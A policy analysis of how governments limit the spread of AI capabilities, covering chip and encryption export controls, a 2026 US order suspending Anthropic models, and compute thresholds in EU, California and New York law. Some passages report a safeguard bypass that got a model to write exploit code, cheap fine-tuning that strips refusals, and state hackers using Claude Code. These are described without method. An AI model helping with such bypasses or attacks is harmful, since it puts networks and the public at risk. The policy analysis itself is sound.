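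American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, show that officials had partly learned this lesson. The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly, since chips with slow connections are harder to use in a large cluster. Nvidia responded by making a chip for China with slower connections. In 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get the same result by combining many smaller chips.

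The effectiveness of the chip controls is still disputed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from CoCom, questions whether they are as powerful as their supporters believe. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening. That is true of many published models, but nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* treats GLM-5.2 as proof that a company can produce a leading open-weight model entirely on Chinese hardware, but notes that the chips remain behind Nvidia's.

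### Encryption and published code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States controlled most encryption software as a munition, and afterwards it still made exporters weaken their products or apply for a licence. The usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 workstations and broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

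Weak keys also exposed people who used American software for legitimate purposes. Online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies sold it. A June 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Some of the weakened code remained in use many years after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick web browsers into using export-grade keys that developers had never removed.

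The other pressure came from people who published code. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the code programmers write, as a book. Officials did not restrict books, so a reader abroad could buy it and scan the pages to get the program, which Zimmermann could not legally send them as a file.

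Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued the government. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel upheld the decision in 1999. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most private buyers abroad after a technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a review if they sent officials the web address.

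American export law has long exempted published information. Officials made an exception for encryption in 1996 and largely ended it in 2000. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two reasons for the exemption: controlling widely available information would be futile, and it would restrict research and public debate. The Commerce Department considers material published if the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Model weights that anyone may download and share appear to meet this test.

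The encryption episode is a poor guide to whether this exemption suits AI. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, though criminals use it too. An AI model that can break into computer networks helps both defenders and attackers, and its effects depend on who acts first. The courts also never settled how far the First Amendment protects code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. A court might well treat weights differently from source code, because a person can read source code to understand a method but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way.

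### The January 2025 rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that developers would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country. It did not cover open-weight models. Officials said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

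The rule also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. This limit would have risen automatically for everyone whenever someone published a better open-weight model, whereas officials had raised the computer limits by hand every year or so.

Companies could also have modified open-weight models and kept the results private. The rule covered such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A company that started with an open-weight model trained on 10^26 operations could have added 2 × 10^25 without a licence, but not 4 × 10^25. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold.

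*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule because the exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The criticism is fair, but to control publication, officials would have had to make another exception to the exemption for published information. They would probably then have had to defend it in court, where they had failed to defend the one for encryption.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It had still not formally rescinded the rule by mid-2026, when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reported that rescission was planned for the end of September. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had meanwhile rejected controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), whose headline describes the position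 as "export, not ban".

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it for defensive security work. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards. The government had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

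Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

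On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company needed a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

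#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had previously sent such letters to stop sales of AI chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground had been used for a worldwide ban of this kind before.

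A developer clearly exports its model if it sends the weights abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which could cover employees who handle weights. Ordinary users, however, receive only the model's answers, and the Commerce Department told companies in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

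The government might answer that a foreign company could distil the model by asking it enough questions, so giving it access might count as slowly handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it strained. The rule on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States does not cover the finished program that a customer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it.

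A better argument is that some of a model's answers might themselves be exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled goods, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Just Security describes tests in which models from four American developers all produced information that would probably fall under weapons export rules. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports banning all foreign access only if the developer's filters do not work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

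An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later, before any court had ruled.

#### The release of GLM-5.2

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the letter. It first offered the model to paying subscribers and published the weights on 16 June, as Willison (2026) records in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, so Graylin and Rosenwasser are slightly wrong to write that anyone could download it on the launch day. They also call the release a reply to the American order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising.

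The timing still helped Z.ai. Its licence let anyone use, change and redistribute GLM-5.2, and no government could later switch off a downloaded copy. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". GLM-5.2 did not replace Mythos 5 for hacking, since AISI's tests put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models, which were older than Mythos 5. But most of Fable 5's customers had been using it for ordinary work, and a slightly weaker model that stayed available could be good enough for them.

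#### How the order ended

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

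A third letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

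Anthropic's tests suggest the original danger was small. The company reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with public models. Officials have published no competing evidence. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter before it went out.

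### Whether officials should have this power

An emergency power could get a dangerous closed model withdrawn quickly, because the model has one owner, who can withdraw it within hours. If testers discover after release that a model will help any user attack hospitals, waiting months for a new regulation would be reckless. Congress's concern that companies might refuse to join voluntary testing also supports some compulsion. Kessler told lawmakers that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review that the president set up on 2 June.

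Rozenshtein accepts that the order had a plausible legal framework but objects to how officials used it. They had no published standard for how dangerous a model must be to be restricted, relied on disputed technical facts and reportedly planned no similar export controls for comparable models. The order also followed a public quarrel between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of its models, so outsiders could reasonably wonder about the motive. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a system with meaningful standards and a defined process. A few days before losing access to two models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power to block dangerous ones.

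The order was also too broad for its purpose. Officials feared foreign military intelligence services, but the order barred Canadian office workers and some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that as many as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. The order would have covered a smaller share, because it did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, but it would still have excluded many people.

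Graylin and Rosenwasser's larger objection is that such orders push foreign customers towards Chinese and open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of use in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth must have come before June, so price and quality explain it better than the order does. Still, companies now have a reason to avoid suppliers whose products an order can suddenly make unavailable.

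*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) interprets the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Officials may also have lifted it because it had worked as leverage on Anthropic, which added a classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models. Both explanations could be true. Officials also had leverage over OpenAI, whose next model went through a government review, but not over Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

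Khawam's case for controls at the right chokepoints fits this outcome. A developer's hosted service works well as a chokepoint for a closed model, but not for GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded the weights. The remaining chokepoints are the chips used to train the next model and the large cloud services on which people run it.

### China's draft controls

China's government had its own reasons to worry about giving models away. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, as a separate point, for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. A few weeks earlier, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, had reported that Beijing was weighing export restrictions and that Washington was preparing to blacklist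 some Chinese developers.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require permission to export the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or important infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

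The draft differs sharply from the American order in what it counts as an export. A Chinese company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use models through an API, which leaves the weights in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If simplified licensing still requires approval, China would have a check at publication that the United States lacks. If it only requires filling in a form, little will change, because companies already have to register some transfers in advance, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes.

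China could probably run such a check. It requires a security assessment and filing before a company offers a model to the Chinese public, and more than 700 large models had completed both by the end of 2025. But those assessments largely concern what Chinese users may see, and the October draft aims to keep valuable technology in China, so a model good at attacking foreign networks might pass under both.

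### Whether to bar Chinese models

MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that American startups and larger companies widely use Chinese open models. The US government could also restrict this use by barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

A contract rule like this could protect government systems from hidden flaws in a Chinese model, or from dependence on a foreign supplier. It would not affect criminals, because it would apply only to federal contractors. It could also leave some defenders with weaker tools. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

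MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues instead for mandatory safety tests of every model, American or foreign. MacCarthy reports that the government's current voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. Mandatory tests would be difficult to enforce, because American regulators can fine a cloud company that offers an untested model but can't make Z.ai wait for a test before publishing one. Licensing downloads would not work well either. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check every customer's identity, which would end open access.

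### Controls at each stage of release

| Stage | Control | Where governments have tried or proposed it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Licences for advanced chips | United States since 2022 | Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and more efficient training |
| Before publication | Licences for sending closed weights abroad | January 2025 rule, which never took full effect | A developer that decides to publish |
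| Before publication | Limits on who may use a hosted model | June 2026 order | Stolen accounts, and similar models from other developers |
| At publication | Permission to post weights | Possibly China's October 2026 draft | Developers in countries without the rule |
| After publication | Bans on using certain models | Under debate in the United States for Chinese models | Anyone who ignores the ban or runs the model privately |
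| After publication | Tests for models that cloud companies offer | MacCarthy's proposal, if applied to hosting services | People who use their own computers |

Governments have the most power to limit a model's spread before it is published, but they use that power mainly on closed models and chips. American law exempts published models from export controls. This is sensible for models that everyone already has, since restricting them would achieve little, but it also protects the first person to release a new one. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for weights that are already published and require a safety test before a developer releases a model above some level of ability. They would still have to decide which models need the test, and a limit based on computation would become outdated, just as the MTOPS limits did.

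### The four questions

Export controls are more effective when a capability depends on a scarce physical input. Fast computers stopped being scarce within a few years, and officials then spent a decade raising limits that no longer restricted much. Advanced AI chips are still scarce enough for controls to raise the cost of training. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so chip controls do more to slow the development of new models than to restrict the use of existing ones.

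*Does the work leave traces an outsider can see?* Exporters of large computers had a delivery address. The developer of a closed model has accounts and logs, but the June order showed how little these reveal about who the users are. Anthropic could not distinguish Canadian users from American ones, let alone identify a Chinese intelligence officer using a borrowed account.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but even Z.ai cannot now withdraw the 1.5 terabytes of weights it published four days after the letter. The encryption program PGP, a much smaller file, could not be withdrawn either after its release in 1991.

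Whether a developer can be made to cooperate depends partly on which government has power over it. Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought mistaken because it has offices, employees and customers in the United States. Z.ai answers to the Chinese government. Only officials in Beijing could require a test of hacking ability before the most capable open-weight models are released, and they would need to be persuaded that attacks on other countries' networks are China's problem too. The best argument may be that Chinese companies run the same browsers and much of the same server software as everyone else.

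## Laws that use training compute to decide whom to oversee

Some laws require AI developers to test their models, report on them and protect them from theft. The European Union, California and New York all chose training compute as the main criterion for deciding which developers have these duties. A company can calculate training compute, like the computer speeds used in 1990s export controls, without finding out what its product can do. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The two American states set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

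### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because that is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough rule. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Evidence about the model can override the rule. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose. An unusually able model may also qualify even if its training compute was below the threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that in 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be.

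Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Its developer must test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. Developers can learn this before training begins, because they reserve their chips in advance.

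A developer can dispute the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but must meet the duties while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the duties by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

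Open-source developers are exempt from some duties, but only if their models are below 10^25. They don't have to provide technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify, but a developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public.

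In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the Act's overall structure remains intact, and the compute thresholds do not appear to have changed. The main change for model developers is that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to the European Parliament, this also covers firms within the same group. The amendments also ease the rules for "small mid-cap" firms, which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, though a firm that small could still train a dangerous model.

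### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) uses both training compute and revenue as criteria. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

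Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

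Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a startup that crossed 10^26 operations would have to publish a report but would face no penalty under that clause for failing to.

New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and model reports. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it makes large developers register with a new office in the Department of Financial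 Services and pay for the office's work.

An earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The final definition leaves these models out, although distillation is one of the easiest ways to get around a compute threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | 10^26 | 10^26 |
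| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
| Open-weight models | Exempt from some duties below 10^25 if the licence qualifies | No exemption | No exemption |
| Firms that modify a model | Covered if they add more than a third of the original compute | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
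| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws also differ on stolen weights. The EU's AI Office expects developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to report a theft as a serious incident. In California and New York, a theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, which may happen long after the weights have spread.

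Federal officials may try to overturn the state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order does not repeal any state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York completed its law three months after the order. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both states can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

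### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model in the EU, but a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10^25) and about 3% of the American threshold (10^26). A model with the same number of active parameters would need 45 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 450 trillion to reach the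 American one.

The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. Someone who put the full number into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU's line. Outsiders can do the calculation only if the developer publishes both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

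A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips capable of 300 trillion operations per second, running at about half speed. That comes to roughly 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

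The larger uncertainty is about which compute to include. Developers must count the compute they used to generate private training data, even for samples they threw away. They need not count failed experiments or the training of a stronger model that they distilled. Suppose a developer distills a model with 100 billion active parameters by generating a trillion tokens with it. Generating text takes only two of the six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, so this adds about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU's threshold. The developer would not have to count the operations used to train the stronger model, which might have been 3 × 10^25.

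Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If algorithms improve at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 3.6 × 10^24 a year later, which is close to what DeepSeek-V3 used.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Under the EU guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model.

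Suppose a company publishes a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so a firm that modifies it can use up to a third of that, 10^25, before the duties apply. A medical software firm trains it further on 2 trillion tokens of health records and research. This takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, 4% of the original. The firm would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

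Suppose someone fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens of examples to remove its refusals. That takes 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the limit. This change could be far more dangerous than the first, but it is too small for the rule to cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rule, which officials wrote mainly for larger modifications.

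This gap would be smaller if the original developer had to plan for others removing its model's refusals. The guidelines give some support for requiring this, because they justify the limit partly on the grounds that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. Removing refusals is easy to foresee, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP should test it without refusals before publishing the weights. Developers below that threshold have no such duty.

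If a firm can't estimate how much compute the original training took, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A firm can also push a model over the higher threshold by training it further. DeepSeek-V3 is below that threshold, but a firm that added 7 × 10^24 operations would have to count the original training too, for a total of about 1.03 × 10^25.

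SB 53 is less clear about whether it covers someone who fine-tunes another company's model. Its compute total includes the original training and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a covered model is covered too. But the law also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold. The more natural reading is therefore that someone who makes only a small change to another company's model is not covered.

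### Ability that the threshold doesn't count

A model can become more capable without further training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and argue that they weaken any oversight based mainly on testing a model before release. They describe three types of non-model gains.

An inference gain comes from using more compute when the model answers, such as by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and combining the best parts. One such method let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A legal threshold based on training compute would not count this extra compute.

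Systems gains come from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for its hacking campaign. Building such software takes skill, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it cheaply. The low end of the estimate that Kembery cites is a fivefold gain. Even that would make DeepSeek-V3 perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations, while the total counted under the law would stay at 3.3 × 10^24.

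An asset gain comes from something the developer's testers did not have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They acknowledge that these gains are very hard to estimate because outsiders cannot see the assets. Few groups have such assets, so these gains matter more for governments than for most small actors.

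One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and most other impressive examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the most capable systems will probably keep depending on the best models, but they reply that more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability with weaker ones. For open-weight models, that reply matters more than the objection.

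Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and Google would benefit if regulators moved some responsibility to the firms that build on its models. But the paper proposes extra oversight of those firms and of cloud services on top of the duties on model developers. It also describes problems with this oversight. Cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of inference compute, for example, but misuse might look like ordinary heavy use, and reading customers' data raises privacy problems. Rules for organisations also work poorly when nobody knows who is running an open-weight model.

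### The case for keeping thresholds

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability but considers it the most suitable measure at present. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Developers can calculate it before training, while a capability test needs a finished model, people who know how to test it, and agreement on what counts as dangerous. A university or small firm can usually tell in a few minutes that it is far below the threshold, so it need not pay for tests.

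Thresholds also keep the regulator's work manageable. The AI Office could not closely examine every model above 10^23 FLOP, but it can examine the much smaller number above 10^25. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to look at first, though a weaker one for ignoring the rest.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. The Commission already has the power to add benchmarks, change the thresholds and designate models that were trained with less compute but prove as capable as the leading ones. If AISI or another tester showed that a model trained with well under 10^25 floating-point operations was unusually good at hacking, the Commission could designate it, and the open-source exemption would no longer apply to it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider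 whether outsiders could check who is covered.

Updating a threshold, though, can make it less useful for overseeing dangerous capabilities as they spread. The AI Act defines the highest class of ability by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise over time. California's review is likewise meant to keep the state's definition at the frontier. Both approaches spare smaller developers as training at the frontier gets more expensive, but they also let a dangerous model drop out of the top class without becoming any safer. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

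A fixed test of dangerous ability would deal with this better than a moving compute threshold. Regulators could keep compute as the first filter for large developers and also test any widely downloaded model that comes close to a chosen level of skill in hacking or biology. Regulators would have to pay for many of those tests, because small developers may not be able to afford them.

### Enforcement so far

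The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a series of escalating steps, in which the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that officials prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which they have held with developers since 2025. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

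According to the Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice and are following it to meet their duties on systemic risk. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included smaller European firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha but no Chinese developers. Meta had refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and companies can meet their duties in other ways. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that some within the EU have criticized enforcement as too slow and short of resources.

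The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Those powers are harder to use against a foreign developer with no European office. If the developer's model is open-source and was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the developer need not appoint a representative, so officials may have nobody in the EU to question. A site that hosts the model does not take on the developer's duties. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market but a European company uses the model in a product anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model, which gives officials a better chance of reaching someone.

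An order to withdraw a model would not affect copies people have already downloaded, so the Commission has the most influence over developers that want to keep selling to European customers.

Little public evidence exists yet on how the American laws work. California's emergency office will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, and New York's new office will follow in 2028. Neither summary will name the developers. Incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may be missing, because California only encourages developers to report those.

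## Screening DNA orders

Laws based on training compute do not cover someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals. But to build a virus, that person would probably still need to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA can check the customer and the ordered sequence before shipping, and they do not need to know which AI model the customer used, or whether the customer used one.

Controls built into AI models lack this advantage. For example, Google DeepMind has developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that also works on biological threats, presents it in *Innovation Enables Responsibility* as a way to help DNA companies judge orders. The watermark helps only when a model's developer has added it.

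### How companies check an order

DNA carries genetic instructions in a sequence of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A researcher sends a company the sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Laboratories use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. In 2002, scientists in New York State used it to build poliovirus without a natural sample. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts the cost of the genetic material at $300,000 then and under $1,000 now. IFP, a Washington think tank, published the report, and staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, wrote it. Turning DNA into a virus still takes laboratory skill, which most novices lacked in the trials of AI help.

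DNA synthesis companies first check the customer. Recent standards mostly agree on how to do this, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. The company verifies every customer's identity. If the order contains a "sequence of concern" (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin), the company also checks that the customer does legitimate work and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

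For the second check, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any worrying match. The company then fills the order, refuses it or asks the customer more questions, and it can also tell the authorities. A match alone does not make a customer a suspect, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

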